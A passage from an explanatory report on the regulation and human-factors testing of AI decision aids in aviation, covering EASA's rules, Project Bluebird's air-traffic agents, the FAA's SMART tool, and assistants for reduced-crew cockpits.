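- In an abnormal situation, it should share its diagnosis, its proposed solution and the likely consequences.
- It should be able to change the division of tasks, or accept a change that the human makes.

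EASA also expects a workable human role, with provision for training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. Waller's presentation shows that the agency has moved overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. The move seems right because developers can measure overreliance and partly design it out, whereas almost any statement of ethical concern would pass.

Experiments so far support displaying the AI's confidence more than displaying explanations, but neural networks can produce high confidence scores for inputs unlike anything in their training data. The check on the operational design domain is meant to catch such inputs, so it is perhaps the most valuable item here. However, the check is also software that can be wrong, and it needs its own evidence that it works.

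An AI system that argues persuasively for good plans will probably argue just as persuasively for bad ones, and a crew under time pressure may find a reasoned case harder to reject than a recommendation given without reasons. Measuring this risk requires putting trained crews in a simulator, having the system argue for some bad plans, and counting how often the crews agree.

### The proposal, the joint standard and the FAA

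NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal contains only general requirements. A second proposal will connect them to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services, drone airspace and airports, among others.

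Meanwhile the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts.

EASA's objectives state what a developer must show, but engineers also need an agreed way of showing it. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their draft standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's document list shows a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

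The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled data and stay fixed afterwards, at assurance level C or below. It leaves out human factors, which a separate subgroup will study. Developers may therefore soon have an agreed method for assuring a model but none for showing that a pilot can use it safely.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual products. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA sets no detailed certification rules. It tells applicants to use existing processes wherever they can, to begin with functions of low criticality, and to treat "learned" models, which stay fixed, separately from "learning" models, which continue to change. Where existing methods fail, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for that product in an issue paper.

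Collins Aerospace went through this process with a tool that recommends a cruising altitude. The tool used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy its requirements.

This was a sensible but easy first case. The tool was at level D because it only gave recommendations to a pilot who was always in the loop, so the human check did affect the level, through the hazard classification. That is reasonable at cruising altitude, where bad advice mostly wastes fuel and the crew has time to think. The original algorithm could presumably also supply the right answer for any test input. A camera system for detecting other aircraft has no such source of correct answers, and its user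 may have only seconds to respond.

The two regulators also differ over the joint standard. EASA worries mainly that it will arrive too late to support the new rules. The FAA objects that it focuses on the development process instead of the finished model, and wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

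The FAA has a point, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But the 3/n limit restricts what measurements of the finished model can show when the required failure rate is very low. At level C and below, measurements can provide much of the evidence. Above that, a regulator will also need evidence about the process, and there is no agreement yet on how much would be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, a US research report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

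### Objections from pilots, industry and researchers

Pilots' unions object most strongly to the authority that Level 2 gives to software. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. In a joint position, the ECA and the international pilots' federation insist that AI must support pilots, not replace them (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). Plans for smaller crews make this concern more pressing.

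EASA has partly answered the unions in its public statements. The agency says that it keeps humans in oversight, limits how critical the first systems may be, and bans learning in service. The disagreement remains because a Level 2 system acts automatically by definition. Aircraft already act automatically on fixed rules, as when an Airbus autopilot flies a TCAS instruction, so the unions' case has to rest on machine learning being less predictable than fixed rules. ECA does refer to the technology's current immaturity.

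ECA also calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their processing. Read strictly, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA's guidance is more permissive and calls for additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when the model's logic cannot be fully understood. ECA's stricter position would be safer only if systems that people can understand worked as well, and they often don't for tasks such as recognising aircraft in pictures.

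ECA also warns that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop responding or invent a solution without alerting the user. EASA says that its proposal specifically addresses behaviour outside the intended domain, but only testing can show whether a given system can reliably detect when it has left that domain.

The unions, through ECA, also ask that manufacturers use pilots' operational data only with collective consent, and that an agreement compensate pilots when the data has commercial value. EASA's proposal addresses bias, fairness and personal data, which are separate issues from payment. The dispute could affect safety, since a model trained without data from real flights would probably represent them less well.

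Manufacturers worry more about having to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American approvals would raise costs enough to keep some safety-improving systems off the market. They want both regulators to adopt the joint standard, run pilot projects together and recognise each other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement. They have an obvious interest in cheaper certification, but repeating the same test for a second authority does add little safety, though a second authority that asks different questions may add more.

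The preprint of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) identifies a gap earlier in the process. Learning assurance depends on the operational design domain, but the paper notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define it, and proposes its own method. EASA's MLEAP project addressed part of the problem by studying how to show that data are complete and representative, but developers can only judge this against a domain that someone has already defined.

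The definition also determines how much the operator has to do. A developer who limits the camera system to clear daylight will need less data and get better test results, but the pilot then has to notice when haze puts the aircraft outside those limits and stop relying on a display that may look unchanged.

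## Decision aids for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers already have to notice when a tool is operating outside its limits. They use software that predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts, and they learn on the job which warnings they can ignore. They still have to work out how to resolve the conflicts themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that after more than five decades of research, no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The closest is EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype, which uses rules of thumb instead of modern AI.

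### Minutes ahead and hours ahead

Minute to minute, a controller keeps aircraft apart within a block of airspace called a sector. Between airports, the usual minimum separation is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 40 nautical miles apart at the same altitude, they breach the minimum in a little over two minutes and meet 19 seconds later. An aid that misses such a conflict, or recommends the wrong turn, leaves the controller almost no time to correct the error.

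Traffic flow managers work hours ahead. They compare the number of flights expected to use a runway or sector with the number it can handle, then delay or reroute the surplus. A bad forecast usually leads to a late arrival, wasted fuel or an unused landing slot, and managers often have time to correct it.

Flow errors can still affect safety by increasing the controller's workload. If a faulty forecast sends 20 aircraft into a sector where the controller can manage 15, the controller still has to separate all 20. At Überlingen, two aircraft collided after a lone controller with too much to watch noticed the conflict too late.

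### How British controllers use imperfect tools

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) studied how British controllers use their current tools. They watched controllers at work in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

Some of the tools warn that two aircraft may come too close within a set time. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time, but took more care in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before."

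Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours". A controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others, which is what Lee and See mean by good resolution. Controllers learn the contours from experience and from tips shared within their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect AI tool can still be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak.

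That is plausible, but controllers probably know some of a tool's weaknesses much better than others. They can recognize a false alarm when they see the aircraft pass well clear, but they may not discover a conflict the tool missed until two aircraft get too close. The study did not count missed conflicts, or real conflicts that controllers dismissed as false alarms.

The pattern of a model's errors also has to stay stable. Retraining can change where the model makes errors, and the tips collected by a watch of controllers would then be out of date without anyone knowing.

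*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, November 2026) adds two other kinds of trust. The first is interpersonal. With a familiar colleague, controllers use unspoken agreements and shortcuts that get aircraft through faster and save fuel, while with a newcomer they are more formal and spell out their intentions. The second is institutional. Controllers give even a newcomer some trust because they trust the training and licensing behind the job. They are more guarded about trusting technology. They compare one tool with another, draw on what they know about how each works, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone.

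A new software agent has no licence, and controllers do not yet know how it behaves. Project Bluebird, a British research programme, has tried to provide something like a licensing exam for these agents.

### Project Bluebird's agents and the trainee exam

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), its core goal is to create an environment where developers can train and test AI agents that control traffic. The environment is built around a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of British airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that the twin combines historical and live NATS data with a model that produces a range of plausible flight paths. A single predicted path would make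 the agents' job too easy, because real aircraft climb and turn at different rates.

The twin's flight model uses machine learning, but the two agents the project has tested with the exam do not. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and altitudes. It repeatedly varies these and keeps the changes that make the whole plan safer or more efficient.

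Carvell and colleagues adapted the exam from the five-month basic course that all new NATS trainees take. Developers could try their agents on about 30 practice exercises. The agents then controlled traffic in three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and graded them. A certified assessor made the final judgement.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
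|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed because a trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass. In their comments on safety, however, the assessors recorded no case in which either agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum distance. They marked Hawk down for one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation, and Falcon for similar lapses.

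Ensuring separation means giving instructions that remain safe if the controller says nothing more. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the altitude of another crossing its path, and the computer predicts they will pass six miles apart. Clearing the whole climb at once is legal if the prediction holds, but a well-trained controller stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind can't bring them together.

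The habit of ensuring separation would matter even more in a human-machine team. If an agent that ensures separation fails, the controller who takes over starts with aircraft that are safe for the moment. But if two aircraft needed the agent's next instruction to stay apart, the controller takes over a conflict and may not know about it.

The assessors' criticism is also better evidence than the absence of any loss of separation, because the three exercises lasted only 90 minutes in total. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, that result is compatible with as many as two losses an hour.

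The grades are somewhat rough. As a check, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, well above chance but far from full agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. Hawk's improvement may also be partly specific to this exam, because its developers revised Hawk in response to the assessors' comments on the first attempt.

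The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, and it tests the agent alone. A pass would show that the agent had learned the basics of the job on simplified traffic, but not that a controller could work with it.

### Watching an agent think

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) took a first step towards studying controllers and agents as a pair. They had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and say aloud what they thought. The display highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, those that limited what the agent could do with a given flight, and listed the agent's recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

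The highlighting helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk was treating a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead. The controllers dismissed the risk because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

Falcon's display showed complete plans for every flight, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret". Any agent that outperforms people by weighing many flights at once has this problem, because the controller may not have time to read a full explanation of its reasoning.

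Procter and colleagues found that transparency did not guarantee trust. Controllers marked the agents down when their technique fell short of professional standards, even if nothing unsafe had happened, and repeated failures made the controllers steadily more negative. A good display should arguably have this effect. But the findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers also had no traffic of their own to handle, so the sessions cannot show whether the display would lead a busy controller to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

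### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers may reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem another way. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) tested this with 16 professional controllers in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks like They Think?*. They first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later they presented the same traffic in disguise, along with advice that appeared to come from software. The advice was actually either a replay of the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different solution to the same conflict.

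Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', rated them more highly and responded to them faster. But they sometimes rejected their own solutions, believing a machine had produced them.

Those rejections have at least two possible explanations. Controllers may have been suspicious of the supposed machine, or they may be inconsistent, since most conflicts have several good solutions and a person may choose differently on another day. Suspicion might fade with experience, but if controllers are inconsistent, they would sometimes reject even a perfect copy of their own style.

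A later European project, MAHALO, trained machine-learning models on individual controllers' decisions so that the advice would match the person receiving it. Personalised advice might well make a new tool easier to introduce, but it would also weaken the controller's check on the tool. A model that copies one controller's habits will tend to copy that controller's blind spots, and the controller can easily approve advice that resembles their own thinking without checking it again. In the team-accuracy formula, matching the controller's style should raise the rate at which the controller follows right advice, but it probably also raises the rate for wrong advice.

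Personalisation may also suit the individual controller better than the team. Procter and Rouncefield found that watches differ in how they use tools and airspace, and controllers rely on knowing what their neighbours will do. If controllers in adjoining sectors each had a personalised agent, they could find it harder to predict each other's actions.

### Skill and the traffic picture

Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways to pair a controller with an agent. In one, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller steps in when its proposed action looks wrong. On EASA's scale, the first would be Level 1B and the second at least Level 2.

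The second arrangement carries the greater risk to skill. Controllers build a mental picture of where each aircraft is, where it is going and which ones will need attention, and they keep it current largely by making decisions about the traffic. A controller who only approves solutions has less reason to maintain this picture, but may need it most when the agent fails.

Britain already treats the skill as perishable. Controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector. If regulators counted supervision towards those hours, the rule could lose much of its force. Take a controller who gives 60 instructions an hour by hand, or 840 in 14 hours. If an agent gave the instructions and the controller overrode one in 50, the same hours would include about 17 decisions to do something different. (Both rates are hypothetical.)

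The best direct evidence concerns controllers' mental picture of the traffic rather than their long-term skill. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) report simulator experiments in which a reliable conflict-detection aid helped controllers detect conflicts and reduced their workload. But when the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to find it than when they worked without the aid. The students in Skitka's study showed the same pattern on a much simpler task.

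There is also evidence that aids need not erode skill. The British controllers have used conflict-detection tools for years, and Procter and Rouncefield found them still refining their technique and their sense of when to doubt the tools. The tools' faults may be part of the reason, because controllers practise conflict detection when they weed out spurious alerts, and they would lose that practice with a much better tool.

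Unaided control isn't a realistic standard either, since Procter and Rouncefield write that controllers could not manage current traffic levels without decision-support tools. If the tools fail today, controllers have to separate the aircraft already in the sector while their colleagues stop sending more. A controller working with an agent would need to be able to do the same, and switching the agent off without warning in a simulator would test this.

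Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, continuing hands-on control and training people in the agent's methods and limits. Hands-on control seems the most useful of these, but the agent saves no labour while a controller works without it, so a provider that is short of staff will be tempted to cut hands-on hours.

### SMART and the flow of American traffic

The largest new AI system in air traffic management, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), helps manage traffic flow. The FAA began limited use of it around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. Air Space Intelligence, which had made routing software for airline dispatchers, is building SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing flow management system. SMART uses machine learning, and Davis describes it in *What is the SMART AI tool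 used in American airports?* as predictive rather than generative AI.

The platform combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times that would avoid the problem. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* traces what happens next:

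- FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia.
- The command centre sends them to individual control facilities.
- Managers at each facility decide whether to put them into effect.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that the agency would also use SMART to recommend changes to airlines' schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026).

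Several people can therefore reject a recommendation before it affects a flight, and unlike a Patriot crew, they usually have hours to do so. But reviewers who all consult the same forecast may all accept the same mistake. The reviewers also don't include the controller who will handle the traffic. Controllers keep their authority over separation, so they can still turn an aircraft away from a conflict. In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), members of Congress asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and how the FAA would record such cases.

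The FAA's main aims for its AI data tool are fewer delays and cancellations, less wasted fuel and more predictable flights. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is not meant to improve safety, but the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, claims that it helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. Both could be true, since a less congested sector is easier to control. If so, the FAA should be measuring controllers' workload, but it has published no such figures.

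When SMART launched, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had not been involved in the tool's "design, testing, or implementation" and so could not judge its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union does not seem hostile to the idea. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that in April the union's president, Nick Daniels, said controllers lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins".

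Leaving controllers out was a mistake even if SMART never affects separation. They know which routes look efficient on a map but cause trouble in practice, and the British research suggests that they learn a tool's weaknesses by using it and talking about it. According to the October letter, some frontline staff heard about the launch only days in advance, or not at all. In Davis's NewsNation report, officials said that testing and employee training had taken place before SMART expanded beyond Washington. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because the letter concerns the launch and the officials were talking about the expansion.

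That expansion came on 10 November, when the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The tool was then 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The FAA said SMART had so far helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. It said one flight from Tampa to Dallas had saved 42 minutes, as Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports.

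These savings total 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons, spread over fewer than four flights a day. That is a reasonable start for a limited trial, but weak evidence that the tool works. The FAA has not said how it estimated what would have happened to these flights without the tool. It also has not published how many recommendations staff rejected, how many made things worse, or whether moving these 180 flights delayed any others. Those figures matter because an average taken only over flights that the tool helped will always show a benefit.

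Twenty-four House Democrats asked on 24 November for the data that justified the expansion. At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, and had expanded it because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. When asked which benchmarks showed that SMART was ready, Bedford named none and pointed to a safety officer working on the project and to SMART's separation from controllers' systems. Bedford also said that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around a fast-moving storm that had forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. The FAA could test this claim by running SMART on the weather data available that morning.

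SMART's separation from controllers' systems limits what a software fault can do directly. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor to the telecommunications failure that stopped flights nationwide on 13 November, three days after the expansion, because the platform does not feed information directly into the control system. But the separation does not protect a controller from a poor plan that managers have approved.

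Flow planning is well suited to a randomized trial because there will be thousands of recommendations, most of them low-stakes. The FAA could apply a random half of the reroutes its reviewers have approved and compare delays, fuel use and sector workload across all the flights affected. It could also log the reason for each rejection and check later whether the forecast behind the rejected advice came true. This would show whether reviewers are catching SMART's errors or rejecting its better recommendations.

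## AI assistants for smaller airline crews and distant spacecraft

SMART advises a chain of people, each of whom can reject its recommendations. Some aircraft manufacturers want software to do the harder job of making up for a pilot who is asleep or not on board. Astronauts far from Earth would need a similar assistant, because mission control could not answer their questions quickly.

### The second pilot's job

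In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and they share the radio calls, checklists and planning. Each checks the other's actions, notices if the other becomes ill, and can object to a bad decision. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet.

Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly the whole way. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether single-pilot flying was feasible. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have only one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025.

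Supporters of smaller crews say little happens during the cruise and crews have been shrinking for decades. In the 1950s, an airliner carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, argue that the earlier cuts succeeded because they came in stages, with proven equipment to take over the work. But those cuts left two pilots who could check each other, and the next cut would remove that check.

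Airlines already let one pilot nap during a flight. EASA's guidance allows up to 45 minutes of "controlled rest", followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. The proposed solo periods are much longer, at 120 to 150 minutes.

The financial case for smaller crews depends on relaxing the limits on pilots' working hours. A flight that outlasts one shift needs four pilots, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, and airlines would save money by carrying fewer. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators planned to relax the limits. Without that change, they expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training and save nothing.

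### What happened when copilots flew alone

That report concluded a safety study that EASA commissioned from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the most direct evidence, which came from nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The automation did not use machine learning.

Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the copilot flew alone. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The copilot could press a button to call the captain, who returned about two minutes later. To allow for grogginess after sleep, the captain was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

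Most copilots coped with the sick passenger. After the hydraulic failures, three of the nine rated their mental workload at 8.1, 10 and 10, which the researchers took to mean they were at or near their limit. Several pilots said the job was manageable only because the A350's autopilot kept working and its checklists were clear. Automation can therefore take over much of a second pilot's workload, unless the fault disables the automation too.

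The assistant was less help with mistakes. One copilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. Another chose to divert to an airport that was closed. The final report says the crew corrected this after the captain returned, and the account of the trial adds that the copilot spotted the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain.

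Rutten and colleagues suggest that a lone pilot could get some of this benefit by talking through the problem aloud, even to a rubber duck. An assistant that prompted pilots to explain their reasons for a diversion might work better, even if it could not work out the right answer.

The trial could not measure how much risk flying alone adds, because no crew flew either scenario with both pilots present throughout. A normal crew might have made some of the same mistakes. The captains had also been awake before they were called back, waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar.

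Even so, five of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in one scenario, and six broke it in the other. In a real emergency, a captain who has just woken up would probably find it even harder to sit and watch. Research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes and that people are poor judges of how groggy they are.

Copilots also said they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, although those who called the captain early in the sick-passenger scenario had less work later. If regulators did relax the limits on working hours, copilots would feel more pressure not to wake the captain, because ending a rest period early might leave the crew without enough legal working time to reach the destination.

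### Noticing that a pilot is ill or asleep

Incapacity is the hardest problem for a lone pilot, because a pilot who needs help may be unable to ask for it. In a 1971 simulation that the final report cites, fellow pilots took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice subtle incapacity, averaging 90 seconds.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment between checks, the average delay before detection would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long as with a second pilot in the next seat. A flight attendant might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

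Software could check for strange inputs, but a pilot in cruise may not need to touch the controls for a long time. Eye-tracking cameras can detect drooping eyelids, though perhaps not reliably behind sunglasses. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacity. Manufacturers told them that the new aircraft would have monitoring systems, but gave no details on how they would work.

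Falling asleep is a more common risk than a heart attack. In a separate A320 simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The problem also exists with two pilots. In a survey of 7,200 airline pilots by the pilots' association ECA, 76.8% said they had had at least one "microsleep" while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks (AVweb, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026). The association campaigns on fatigue, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

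If each pilot is unintentionally asleep for one minute in every 1,000, an aircraft with a lone pilot is unattended for one minute in every 1,000. With two pilots who fall asleep independently, both are asleep for one minute in a million. Pilots on the same overnight flight tend to get tired together, so adding a second pilot reduces unattended time by less than a factor of 1,000, but the reduction is probably still large.

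Loss of cabin pressure would be dangerous for the sleeping pilot. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The pilot flying also could not leave the seat for toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take a little more than two hours apart on average.

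### EASA's decision and the pilots' objections

Rutten and colleagues concluded that it cannot currently be shown that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. This is weaker than finding the idea unsafe, and it partly reflects what manufacturers did not disclose. But it is reasonable to expect the companies that want the change to supply the evidence. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) gave only a preliminary review of full single-pilot flight, where there is no second pilot on board to wake, in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

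*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025, before the study ended, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA also decided to assess "smart cockpit" technology first. After the study, EASA said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025). In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois thinks projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may remain at the research stage for years.

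However, CORDIS's *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications*, an EU research call, still asks for technology that a single pilot could control without a human co-pilot on board.

Pilots' representatives saw the study as confirming their safety concerns, but not as a final verdict, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Tanja Harter, ECA's president, had earlier accused EASA's previous leadership of aligning too closely with industry. Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the study supports the pilots' main point about cross-checking.

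ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, accept AI that offers pilots options they can override. They are wary of eye-tracking and physiological sensors and want their use to be voluntary (de Vos, 2026, *AI Must Support, Not Replace*). This is a problem for manufacturers because those sensors are among the few ways to detect a pilot's incapacity. The privacy concern is legitimate, since an airline could use the same data to discipline a tired pilot. A compromise might be to process the data on the aircraft, raise an alarm if necessary and then delete it, but investigators would want to keep it after an accident.

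### Choosing where to land

Several pilots in the A350 trial wanted a second opinion while they were alone, so they asked for a system that would recommend a diversion airport based on the weather and the aircraft's landing performance.

The crew already had part of such a system. Their electronic flight bag, a computer that replaces paper manuals and charts, had a calculator that worked out how much runway the damaged aircraft needed to land. The crew had to enter the hydraulic failure by hand and specify whether they would use reverse thrust, which helps slow the aircraft after landing.

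All nine crews entered the failure into the calculator, but three left out reverse thrust, although it still worked. The calculator gave those three crews a required runway length of more than 3,400 metres, which ruled out every nearby airport. They flew on to London, adding about an hour to the flight, even though the warning display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether the crews left out reverse thrust by mistake or because they wanted a longer runway and a bigger safety margin.

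They recommend sending failures to the calculator automatically. This would save work but would not have changed these three results, because every crew had entered the failure correctly. To change them, the software would also have to prompt the crew about reverse thrust or show both distances.

A hypothetical choice between two airports shows what a full diversion assistant would have to handle.

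| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Drive to a suitable hospital | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total time to treatment | 80 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Runway length | 3,000 metres | 3,600 metres |

Airport B is better for a sick passenger, although an assistant that ranked airports by flying time would recommend airport A. One crew in the trial made a similar choice, preparing to land nearby without fully considering the limited medical care there. After a double hydraulic failure, A is better if the aircraft needs 2,900 metres of runway with reverse thrust. If somebody leaves reverse thrust out of the calculation, the requirement rises to 3,450 metres and A is ruled out.

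The display therefore needs to show which airports the assistant has rejected and why. A recommendation of B alone would look sensible and hide the mistake, but a pilot who also saw "A: runway 450 metres too short without reverse thrust" would have a chance to notice the wrong setting.

The assistant also needs its own current information. With an up-to-date list of closures, it could have detected that the copilot had chosen a closed airport.

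JARVIS, the EU project on digital assistants, has tested its cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, with pilots in a simulator. Researchers recorded the pilots' decisions about how to continue the flight, along with their workload, situational awareness and trust in the assistant. They want to find out how much AIR-DA could help a pilot who flies alone for part or all of a flight. The team was still evaluating the results when CORDIS published *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. If the trial included any wrong advice, the most useful figure would be how often pilots accepted it.

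### Asking a language model for help

A language model could let a pilot describe a problem in ordinary words instead of searching through menus. Pechlivanis and colleagues summarise their earlier experiment, in which people asked an AI assistant for help with a fuel emergency, a loss of communications and turbulence. Task success averaged 4.6 with carefully structured requests and 2.8 without them, which the researchers describe as a 64% improvement.

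The 64% figure comes from dividing an average score of 4.6 by one of 2.8, and does not mean that people completed 64% more tasks. The summary does not give the scale. If scores ran from 1 to 5, the average rose from 45% to 90% of the available range, which could equally be called a 100% improvement. The summary also omits the number of participants, so readers cannot judge how precise the result is.

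Even if the effect is real, the experiment doesn't show how the assistant compares with a human copilot or with no assistant, because it only compared two ways of asking the same kind of assistant for help. A pilot in serious trouble may not have time to compose a good request. If wording matters this much, designers should try to build an assistant that works even when requests are poorly worded.

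Pechlivanis and colleagues sensibly want training to include assistants that give late, incomplete or conflicting advice. Pilots may otherwise judge an assistant by how well it talks. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, report that people preferred machine teammates with human traits such as conversation and social skills. These traits also raised expectations of what the machine could do, and trust fell when it did not meet them.

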